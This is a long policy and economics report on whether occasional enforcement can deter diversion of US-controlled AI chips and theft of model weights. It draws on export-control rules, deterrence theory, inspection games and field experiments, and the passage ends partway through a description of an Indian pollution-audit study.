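# Can occasional enforcement stop the copying of AI model weights and the diversion of controlled chips?

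## What is copied or diverted, and what counts as episodic enforcement

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, chiefly to keep the chips from China, and from January 2025 to November 2026 its rulebook also had an entry for the files that hold some trained AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is in charge of the controls. Much of its enforcement consists of separate events, such as an officer visiting a warehouse, prosecutors charging a smuggler or a company losing its right to export. BIS does not watch each chip after it leaves the country. It is not known how much copying and diversion these events prevent, and the answer may differ for chips and files.

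### Chips, servers and weights

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is an integrated circuit that performs many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training and running a model. Manufacturers usually mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server, and some newer designs put 72 in a rack. The US control list classifies the chips under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, and computers and components that contain them under ECCN 4A090.

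Whether a chip is on the list depends on its speed, which BIS measures as "total processing performance", or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the length in bits of the numbers involved. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the strictest tier of the control as starting at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the main threshold.

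BIS restricted these chips in 2022 because it concluded that foreign military and intelligence services would use them for planning and logistics, autonomous weapons, weapons design and mass surveillance. The controls also cover servers that contain the chips, because a buyer could otherwise get the chips by buying a server.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until a model's outputs become useful. A model's design and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, but the weights are expensive to produce. For the most advanced models, BIS wrote, they take thousands of advanced chips and months of work. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers build in, such as refusals to help with biological or cyber weapons. BIS gave this as one of its reasons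 for wanting a control on weights.

### One object against any number of copies

A chip is a single physical object with a serial number. It needs power, cooling and a building, and if somebody takes it, the owner has one chip fewer. Outsiders can look for the traces this leaves. BIS guidance of May 2025 advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips also lose value with age. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, some 3.4 times that of the H100, so an enforcement action that only delays a delivery by a year or two still makes the chips less valuable to the buyer.

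Unlike a chip, a weights file can be duplicated without loss, and the owner still has the original after a theft, so a stocktake would not reveal it. BIS warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". Seizing 90 per cent of a stock of smuggled chips removes 90 per cent of its computing power, but a single surviving copy of the weights leaves the holder with the whole model. Suppose investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. Their chance of finding every copy is about 35 per cent if there are ten (0.9 to the tenth power) and about half of one per cent if there are fifty. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the investigators' chances, because in practice investigators would not know how many copies there were.

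The contrast has limits, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on. A shortage of chips therefore restricts how widely a thief can use it, though running a model takes far less computing than training it. Weights also lose value as better models appear. BIS accounted for this in its 2025 control by exempting any closed model weaker than the best model whose weights were already public, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert such a model.

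Keeping chips in place also doesn't always prevent people elsewhere from using their computing power. A company in Shanghai can rent time on a server in Malaysia. *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, from Global News, described how Megaspeed International, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, also provides Chinese firms with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. An inspector who counted those chips would find none missing. Distillation is roughly similar for models. It trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the other model's ability without copying its weights.

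### Episodic and continuous enforcement

Episodic enforcement consists of separate events, with little or no monitoring between them. Continuous enforcement runs all the time, through measures such as access controls on the computers that store a model's weights or automatic checks of a chip's location.

Inspection is the mildest form of episodic enforcement. BIS calls its inspections end-use checks. An officer either reviews a foreign buyer before export (a pre-license check) or visits afterwards to confirm that the goods are present and being used as declared (a post-shipment verification). The findings are true on the day of the visit, but a buyer who expects no second visit can move the goods the next day.

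Raids, seizures and prosecutions come after someone suspects a violation, and they need evidence that will stand up in court. In July 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that its customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Exports to foreign parties on that list need a licence, which BIS often refuses.

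BIS can also take away permission to trade, and for this it does not need a criminal conviction. A denial order bars a person or company from taking part in exports subject to US rules. An addition to the Entity List cuts a foreign buyer off from most American suppliers. BIS can withdraw a special status as well: at the end of 2025 it removed three Chinese facilities from its validated end-user programme, under which approved recipients get certain goods without individual licences. (Miller & Chevalier list that removal among changes of policy and not among penalties. The loss of a licence is not always a punishment.)

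These instruments can serve four aims, and success at one says little about the others:

- *Deterring others.* People whom BIS has never visited or charged hear of a case and decide against the same conduct.
- *Disabling the offender.* A smuggler in prison, or a distributor under a denial order, cannot easily continue, whatever effect the case has on anyone else.
- *Recovering the goods.* Officers take the chips back, or stop them at the port.
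- *Gathering information.* An inspection or a search shows how the goods moved and who paid for them, and so where to look next.

For chips, all four are possible. A raid that deters nobody may still recover a few hundred servers. For weights, recovery is mostly ruled out once a copy has been taken, because nobody can establish that the last copy is gone. Punishment can still deter the next thief, and an investigation can still find the security gap that let the file out. Episodic enforcement therefore depends far more on deterrence for weights than for chips.

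### The law on chips in December 2026

The present rules date largely from 19 November 2026, when a BIS interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect. An interim final rule is binding while the agency still collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

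Before the rule, exporters needed a licence to send controlled chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one for any destination if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of destinations, as places with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the new total at about 45. BIS decides applications for the five added countries case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls.

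Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent need no licence in the five countries if the supplier reports to BIS each month. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), the reports must give the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, but the article does not list serial numbers. If that list is complete, BIS will know how many chips went to a given company in Johor but not which ones, so an officer who later finds an H100 elsewhere could not trace it through the reports alone.

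The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement, which dates from changes BIS made in July 2026. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes approval. Shipments need no licence if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved parties. The new controls on data centres still apply.

Policy towards China itself has loosened in one respect. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency has reviewed licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Among other conditions, the Federal Register (2026) limits a supplier's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount it ships to American customers, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

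The biggest new measure of November 2026 is a control on how data centres use their chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The National Law Review calculates that a data centre passes the threshold with its 758th H100, or its 95th eight-chip server. Five racks of the newer GB200 type are also enough. Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing the capacity among several sites, because BIS adds up the sites that work as one pool.

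"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, and exporters must be able to show BIS how the data centre checks the ownership of its customers. If the data centre refuses to supply that information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping. The control also applies after delivery. An operator who later starts selling capacity above the threshold to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), so their deadline is 17 February 2027. BIS exempted computing used only to rank or recommend products and content. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States.

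Chinese firms can also design their own chips and have them made abroad. For these chips, the rule narrows the ways a foundry can show that a chip falls outside the strictest tier. BIS had already addressed this question in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

The legal basis for the data-centre control is uncertain. BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. The bill passed the House but has not become law, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS can impose all of the rule without it. BIS also claims that a 2023 provision already required a licence where a company from an embargoed country remotely used more than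 half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that breached that provision to report themselves. Many of them will have read the earlier advice and thought their business lawful, so past penalties cannot have deterred them.

Customer checks and monthly reports make enforcement of the new rule somewhat more continuous, at least on paper. But private companies do the checking, and BIS will audit records or visit sites to find out whether they did it honestly, so that part of enforcement is still episodic.

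### Weights after the end of ECCN 4E091

The United States now has no dedicated export control on model weights. BIS created one in January 2025, ECCN 4E091, as part of the "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, as were published models that someone had trained a little further. For exports outside the United States and 18 partner countries, BIS would have presumed that licence applications should be denied, because "even one case of diversion" could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's full capabilities. Companies using the licence exception to store such weights abroad would have had to meet set security conditions.

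On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due, BIS announced that it was abandoning the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the November rule removed it along with the provision that extended the weights control to models trained abroad on American chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS never enforced the weights control, so its record provides no evidence of whether such a control would work.

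Stolen weights still fall under more general laws. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, with heavier penalties if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue and, in extraordinary cases, lets a court order the seizure of property to stop a secret from spreading. Both laws apply only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers outsiders who break into a system. It is weaker against employees, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not violate it by misusing files they are entitled to open.

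General export law probably covers some cases as well. BIS has long treated sending software abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Unpublished weights seem likely to count as software or technology under the regulations. If they do, sending them to an embargoed destination or to most parties on the Entity List requires a licence, even if the control list has no entry for weights.

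ECCN 4E091 mainly affected lawful holders of model weights, since a thief would not have applied for a licence. It did so through its conditions for keeping weights in foreign data centres, which were the closest it came to continuous enforcement. Now that those conditions are gone, federal law on the theft of weights consists almost entirely of penalties and lawsuits after the fact, and day-to-day protection is left to the companies that own the weights.

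## What deterrence theory predicts about occasional enforcement

Economists usually treat an offence as a bet. Someone thinking of diverting chips or copying a model's weights compares what they would gain if they got away with it with what they would lose if they were caught. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, gave this account its standard form. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. In his account, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses, and the authorities can change some of those losses.

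### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that an offence brings a gain G if it goes undetected and a loss F if the authorities catch the offender, which they do with probability p. An offender who cares only about the average outcome will hold back if

pF > (1 − p)G, which is the same as F/G > (1 − p)/p.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derived an equivalent condition for a state deciding whether to break an arms control treaty. If p, the chance of being caught, is 0.10, the loss from being caught must be more than nine times the gain from an undetected violation to deter the state. The loss must be more than three times the gain if p is 0.25, and more than a quarter of the gain if p is 0.80. By the same condition, a smuggler who expects to make $1 million on a shipment must face a loss of more than $9 million to be deterred when p is 0.10, but just over $250,000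 is enough when p is 0.80.

Becker defined p as the share of offences that end in a conviction, which is smaller than the share detected. An inspector may find an empty rack without learning who moved the servers, or investigators may identify a suspect whom they cannot arrest. If inspectors detect a quarter of all diversions and 30 per cent of those detections lead to punishment, p is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The required ratio is then about 12.3, compared with 3 if every detection led to punishment.

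Becker also assumed that convicted offenders keep their gain. Deterrence then requires pF > G, so F/G must exceed 1/p, which is one more than the threshold if they forfeit the gain.

| Chance of punishment (p) | Required F/G if the offender forfeits the gain | Required F/G if the offender keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The middle column applies to chips that officers can seize, and the right-hand column applies to weights, since the thief may have passed on a copy before the arrest. The difference between the columns hardly matters when p is low but matters a lot when p is high. If officers recover four shipments in five, even a light fine makes smuggling unprofitable, but deterring a thief of weights still takes a penalty larger than the whole value of the theft.

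Becker argued that occasional enforcement can save money. Police and courts are expensive, so a government can catch fewer offenders and punish each more heavily, keeping the expected punishment, pF, the same. He thought this might explain why England and similar countries punished crime so harshly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries while catching few criminals. But if offenders like risk, making punishment rarer and harsher in this way increases crime. Becker cited studies of seven felonies in the United States which found that offending usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, and he took this as a sign that those offenders liked risk.

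The trade-off also requires that F can keep rising, which it can't for many of the people who divert chips or steal weights. A court can't collect more than the offender has, so a shell company with $50,000 in the bank risks only $50,000, whatever the fine. Prison raises F for individuals but not for companies. A buyer who lives in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, may lose little more than the ability to travel and to deal with American banks and suppliers. State backing lowers F further, because a government can pay the fine, replace the goods and protect the people involved. The government may also value the chips or weights far above their market price, which raises G.

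Once the most an offender can lose, F, has reached its ceiling, deterrence can grow only if the chance of punishment, p, rises. An offender who stands to gain G is deterred only if p > 1/(1 + F/G). If F is twice the gain, p must exceed one third. If F is half the gain, p must exceed two thirds, and if it is a tenth of the gain, 91 per cent. Periodic inspections are unlikely to make the chance of punishment that high.

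Large companies have assets within reach of American courts, so F looks high for them. But the person who decides to make the sale may not bear the penalty. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) showed in *Profitable Misconduct* that when deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties aimed at the company and even those aimed at the managers themselves. They also found that discounts for companies that report themselves or run compliance programmes can increase the total harm by making misconduct more profitable. This is relevant to BIS, which is asking companies to report past breaches of its remote-access rules. A discount lowers F, but a report that BIS would otherwise never have received raises p, so how much the finding matters here depends on how many of those breaches BIS would have found anyway.

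### The inspection game

So far p has been fixed, but in practice an agency chooses how often to inspect, and the people it inspects respond. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s, when they began to analyse the verification of arms control treaties. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the work that followed, which extends to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

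In a small example of such a game, a foreign buyer has received a consignment of controlled chips and can either comply with the licence or divert them. The export agency can either visit or not. A buyer that diverts the chips gains $1 million if the agency doesn't visit and loses $4 million if it does. Each visit costs the agency $50,000 and always exposes a diversion in time to recover the chips. A missed diversion does $1 million of harm. The table gives the agency's result first and the buyer's second, in millions of dollars.

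| | Buyer complies | Buyer diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Agency visits | −0.05, 0 | −0.05, −4 |
| Agency does not visit | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |

Neither the agency nor the buyer can settle on one course of action. If the agency never visits, the buyer diverts the chips. If the buyer always diverts them, the agency should always visit, and then the buyer should comply. But visiting a buyer who always complies wastes money, so the agency stops visiting and the buyer goes back to diverting chips.

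The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random and neither can do better by changing its odds. The agency visits 20 per cent of the time, because at that rate the buyer's expected loss from diverting (0.2 × $4 million) equals the expected gain (0.8 × $1 million). The buyer diverts 5 per cent of the time, because at that rate the expected harm (0.05 × $1 million) equals the $50,000 cost of a visit.

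Some diversion therefore persists, and a heavier penalty does not reduce it. If the buyer stands to lose $9 million instead of $4 million, the agency saves money because it needs to visit only 10 per cent of the time, but the buyer still diverts 5 per cent of the time. This result depends on the agency not keeping the fines. Avenhaus worked out a similar game for ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport, where the transport association keeps the fines. In that game, passengers dodge the fare with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine, so higher fines reduce fare-dodging.

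The Munich case also shows how random inspection can fail. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that they were checking about as often as his model required, so the fines should have covered the cost. He suggested that one reason for the shortfall was that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. A chip distributor who gets a week's notice of a visit has a similar advantage.

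An agency does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it announces a 21 per cent chance of a visit and everybody believes it, the buyer's best response is to comply every time, so one extra percentage point of visits removes the remaining 5 per cent of diversion. Avenhaus and colleagues call this inspector leadership. Its weakness is political, because an agency that succeeds will find nothing on its visits but must keep paying for them. In a version by von Stengel (2014), the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side behaves legally as long as some inspections remain. So if buyers can see that an agency has spent its travel budget by September, they know they can divert chips without being inspected for the rest of the year.

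A stricter test catches more violators but also wrongly accuses more honest buyers, such as those who moved a server for repair and lost the paperwork. Avenhaus showed that once such false alarms are possible, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium of the simple game, because an inspector facing an honest buyer would prefer not to inspect at all. Leadership solves this problem too. The inspector credibly announces how strict the test will be, choosing the lowest false alarm rate at which the buyer still complies.

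In inspection games, the inspector knows whom to inspect, and that party is also the possible offender. This describes a data centre with a fixed address fairly well. It is a poor description of a smuggler who buys through a new company each time, because the agency does not know whom to visit. It fits the theft of model weights even less well, because an inspector would visit the developer that holds the weights, who is the likely victim, while the thief would be somewhere else. Such visits could deter developers from neglecting security, but that is a different offence from stealing the weights.

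### Predictable or random visits

An agency with few inspectors has to decide whether to concentrate them or spread them thinly, and whether to announce its plan. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) studies the same choice in schools, where a teacher can announce exactly what a test will cover or keep pupils guessing, and uses the policing of speeding as a metaphor. Lazear found that incentives should be concentrated where people find it hard to do what the authority wants, and that monitoring should be predictable if it is very expensive and random otherwise.

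Deterrence often has a threshold, so a few inspections can deter more diversion if they are concentrated on fewer sites. Suppose 100 warehouses hold controlled chips, and each owner would lose three times the gain from diversion if an inspector visited. An owner then complies only if the chance of a visit is above 25 per cent. If an agency makes ten visits a year and picks at random from all 100, each owner faces a 10 per cent chance, and all 100 divert. If it announces that it will pick from a list of 39, each owner on the list faces a chance of about 26 per cent, and those 39 comply. With 26 visits a year, the agency could pick from all 100 and deter every owner.

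Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) generalised this argument in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. In their example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they check at random, everyone faces a 50 per cent chance of being caught, which deters nobody, and the crime rate is one half. If they announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, the brown-eyed would-be offenders commit no crimes and the crime rate falls to a quarter.

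Whether concentrating checks on one group deters more offending than spreading them evenly depends on how the share of people who offend falls as the chance of a check rises. The police should treat everyone alike if the first few checks deter many people and later ones deter fewer, but should concentrate if checks deter few people until they become frequent. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that the police never need more than two groups, and that police with a larger budget should enlarge the closely watched group while keeping the chance of a check within it the same. They also found that crackdowns become more attractive when the authorities can process only a limited number of cases. Crackdowns produce fewer cases because people in the watched group offend little and those in the other group are seldom checked. An agency that can prosecute only a few smugglers a year faces this kind of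 limit.

A "crackdown" in this model is narrower than what most officials mean by the word. The police choose the group arbitrarily and tell its members beforehand, so a raid that follows a tip-off does not count, and neither does tighter licensing for countries that BIS considers risky. The model also assumes that the police can commit to their plan and, most importantly for chips, that offenders can't easily move from the watched group to the unwatched one. That would be true of groups defined by eye colour, but a smuggler who reads that BIS will concentrate on Malaysian distributors this year can buy through another country. In theory, concentration works best on buyers whom only near-certain detection would deter, but they also have the most to gain from switching.

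If an agency chooses its target group at random, it can also estimate how much offending the extra checks deter by comparing that group with the other. Eeckhout and colleagues applied this method to speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where police announced some radar controls in advance and carried out others without notice. They estimated that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost. BIS could use the method only if it also made some unannounced visits to the unwatched group, since otherwise it would not see the offences there.

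In both of these models, everyone decides only once. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) considered inspections that go on indefinitely. A firm provides a product or service whose quality is either high or low. Quality changes at random, but the firm's effort makes high quality more likely, and the public learns the quality only through an inspection. The firm profits from its reputation for quality. The regulator pays for each inspection and wants the firm to make a full effort at all times.

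The best inspection schedule depends on what the regulator wants. If it mostly wants to keep up the firm's effort to comply, visits should be random, with the same chance of a visit each week however long ago the last one was, because a firm that knows the date can clean up beforehand and relax afterwards. If the regulator mostly wants information, for example to decide which firms should keep a licence, visits should come at fixed intervals, because a random visit soon after another reveals little that is new. When both purposes matter, the best policy is to leave each firm uninspected for a set period after a visit. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms and moves the rest to a list from which it picks at random.

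This model is reasonable for a large data centre that must check who owns its customers. Checking takes continuous effort, lapses are hard to see from outside, and the operator could lose business after a bad report. The model fits a shell company set up to buy one shipment much less well, because such a company has no reputation to lose. Varas and colleagues also treat fines as secondary and assume the regulator commits to its whole inspection policy at the start.

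A promise to inspect at random is hard for outsiders to check, because a long gap between visits could be chance or neglect. If a regulator promises to inspect every March, outsiders can easily tell when it misses a visit. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator that cannot commit to future inspections and a firm that can report its own breaches. In the best equilibrium, inspections come in regular cycles that pause while the firm is reporting a breach, and the regulator still gets the maximum possible compliance. An agency whose inspection budget may change every year is closer to this regulator than to one that can commit permanently. So random visits are the better choice against deliberate diversion if buyers trust the agency to keep making them, and a fixed calendar is safer if they don't.

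Neither schedule does much once inspections stop altogether. Eeckhout and colleagues describe an older view among criminologists, that a crackdown works as a bluff: a brief show of force leads people to overestimate the risk afterwards. Lawrence Sherman, who held it, recommended well-publicised crackdowns followed by secret "backdowns", and warned that overuse would exhaust the bluff. Residual deterrence of this kind depends on what offenders can observe. A smuggling network that sends goods every week learns quickly that the inspectors have gone, while someone who plans a single theft has no such way of finding out. (How fast the effect fades is an empirical matter, which field experiments have measured.)

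### Inspecting past violators more often

An agency can also treat people differently according to their record. Economists became interested in this because firms in the United States complied with environmental rules a good part of the time, even though enforcement seemed too weak to explain it. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory dealing*, note that the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and that the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, explained the compliance with a dynamic model in which an agency that can't raise its fines can still make a violation costly by inspecting the violator more often from then on.

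An example with invented numbers shows how much this can achieve. A firm gains 1 in each month that it violates the rules undetected, and the largest possible fine is 2, so it complies only if the chance of inspection is above one third. An agency that can inspect 30 per cent of firms each month and picks them at random gets no compliance at all. Suppose instead that the agency keeps two lists, and each firm on the ordinary list has a 10 per cent chance of inspection each month. Any firm caught violating moves to the second list for ten months, where the monthly chance is 50 per cent. A firm on the ordinary list violates the rules and is caught after ten months on average. It complies while on the second list, because it would lose an average of 0.5 a month by violating. Over time each firm complies for half the months, and the agency still inspects an average of 30 per cent of firms each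 month.

Record-based inspection depends on firms keeping the same identity, but a smuggler can often start a new company for less than ten months of good behaviour would cost. Buyers can also use an alias, as BIS alleged in the Cadence case. The scheme should therefore work better for established distributors and data centres than for front companies, unless the agency tracks owners and directors as well as company names.

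It may also cost more than the example implies. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that each penalty costs money to impose, so keeping a threat credible is more expensive against frequent violators, whom the regulator must penalize repeatedly, than against firms that rarely offend. An agency with little money for litigation might get more compliance from its marginal cases than from its worst ones.

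Heyes and Rickman explained the puzzle differently. A regulator that deals with the same firm in several places may overlook a violation in one in return for compliance in another. BIS could forgive a multinational distributor's poor paperwork on ordinary electronics in exchange for careful handling of AI chips. This too requires a lasting relationship with the agency, which front companies and anonymous hackers don't have.

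### Violations that a later check cannot undo

These models all concern whether someone breaks the rules. For an occasional inspector, how the harm builds up afterwards also matters. Rothenstein and Zamir, in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, assume that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time between the violation and its detection. Avenhaus makes a similar assumption about the violator's profit. In his example, a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to expose any violation, and the less thorough checks in between are meant to expose it sooner.

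Diverted chips provide computing power day by day, so the diverter benefits only while they keep running. Suppose that a cluster with a useful life of four years is equally likely to be diverted at any time of year, and that an annual inspection always finds it and stops its use. The diverter then gets six months of computing on average, an eighth of the cluster's life. Monthly inspections would reduce this to about two weeks. More frequent inspections therefore also lower the gain G, and with it the penalty needed for deterrence.

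However, the inspector has to be able to stop the use of the chips. If a data centre in Malaysia rents chips to a Chinese company without the necessary licence, the operator can close the account on the day BIS finds out. If somebody has already shipped the chips to Shenzhen, an inspector in Johor can discover only that they are missing. The check may prevent the next delivery to the same distributor, but the diverter still gets the full four years of computing from the first delivery.

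A thief can copy a model's weights within hours. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer in a little over two hours. Avenhaus co-wrote a monograph on inspections over time that includes a class of "critical time" games, in which detection is useful only if it comes within a fixed period. For weights, that period is the time the transfer takes, which is about two hours in this example and less on a faster connection. An audit the next morning may help to catch the thief, but it comes too late to prevent the loss.

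The risk also accumulates. If a thief has a probability h of copying the file in any month, the probability of at least one theft in n months is 1 − (1 − h)^n. With h at 1 per cent, that probability is 11 per cent after one year, 30 per cent after three and 45 per cent after five. If five organisations each hold the weights and independently run the same monthly risk, the probability of at least one theft is 45 per cent after one year.

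This formula does not include the date of an audit. An audit helps only by lowering h in the months that follow, for example because the auditors find an old account that still has access to the file and have it closed. Suppose that each annual audit halves the monthly risk for three months, after which new gaps open and the risk returns to 1 per cent. The probability of a theft within three years then falls from 30 to 27 per cent. Access controls that halve the risk in every month reduce that probability to about 17 per cent. Annual audits would do equally well if the repairs lasted all year, so the comparison depends on how quickly security decays between audits.

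Punishment, too, can protect the weights only by lowering h, and only for thieves who have something to lose, such as an employee with a house and a career in California. That mostly excludes foreign intelligence officers.

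## Field experiments with audits, inspections and police crackdowns

Theory doesn't settle how strongly people respond when the chance of inspection rises, or how long the response lasts. Economists and criminologists have measured both by increasing enforcement for randomly chosen villages, factories or streets and comparing them with the rest. Authorities usually inspect the places they already suspect, so a comparison without random selection would find the most offending where there were the most inspections.

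These experiments concern stolen public money, pollution and street crime, not chips or model weights. Most of the people in them were also easier to hold accountable than a smuggler, because a village head or factory owner has a known address, and the authority that sends the inspector can also punish him.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical grant was about $8,800. Each project normally had a 4 per cent chance of an audit by a central government agency. After budgets were final but before building began, officials in 283 of the villages, in subdistricts Olken chose at random, learned that auditors would definitely come.

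Olken measured theft separately from the auditors. His engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is always lost during construction, so his team also built four short test roads to measure how much is lost when nobody steals.

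In villages without extra audits, 27.7 per cent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages where an audit was certain. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.058). It falls to 4.8 points if villages are compared only within the groups used for the random draw, which effectively discards 13 of the 50 groups. The estimates vary less, from 8.6 to 9.1 points, when they include the culverts and walls built with the roads. Olken concluded that the audits cut missing spending by about eight points, or roughly 30 per cent of the missing money.

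The threat of an audit seems to have caused this drop. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, and the others only afterwards, when the engineers had already measured the road. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups, so the auditors' corrections can't explain much of the effect.

Even so, a 25-fold increase in the chance of an audit removed less than a third of the theft. Audits rarely led to the prosecution of village officials. Auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages, but it was mostly faulty paperwork, such as a badly kept ledger or missing tender documents, which doesn't prove theft. The officials had more to fear from their neighbours, because the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending fell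 to about 6 per cent.

Visits to chip buyers have the same weakness. An incomplete inventory doesn't prove diversion, and the buyer loses little unless BIS then imposes a serious sanction, such as adding it to the Entity List. Olken also tested only two audit rates, 4 and 100 per cent, so his results don't show what an agency would achieve by visiting 20 or 30 per cent of buyers.

Some officials may have switched to favouring relatives when hiring, which the auditors did not check. In the audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely, against an average of 30 per cent for all households. Olken could not rule out that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. A data centre operator who expects officers to count his chips could likewise switch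 from diverting them to renting out their computing power.

The audits did not seem to deter anyone outside the subdistricts where they took place. Among villages without the extra audits, missing spending did not depend on the distance to the nearest audited village. If chip distributors behave the same way, inspecting one will do little to deter others that expect no inspection. A publicised prosecution might deter more of them, but Olken did not test that.

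He also tested a cheaper form of monitoring. His team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exception was spending on labour, where the invitations alone reduced the missing amount by 14 to 22 points, probably because workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay. This suggests that informants help most when the offence harms them. If so, a distributor who loses sales to a smuggler would be a more useful informant than the smuggler's own staff.

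### Changing who pays the auditor

Governments often leave inspection to private auditors, and the firm under inspection usually chooses and pays them. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly audits of this kind from highly polluting plants since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

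- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
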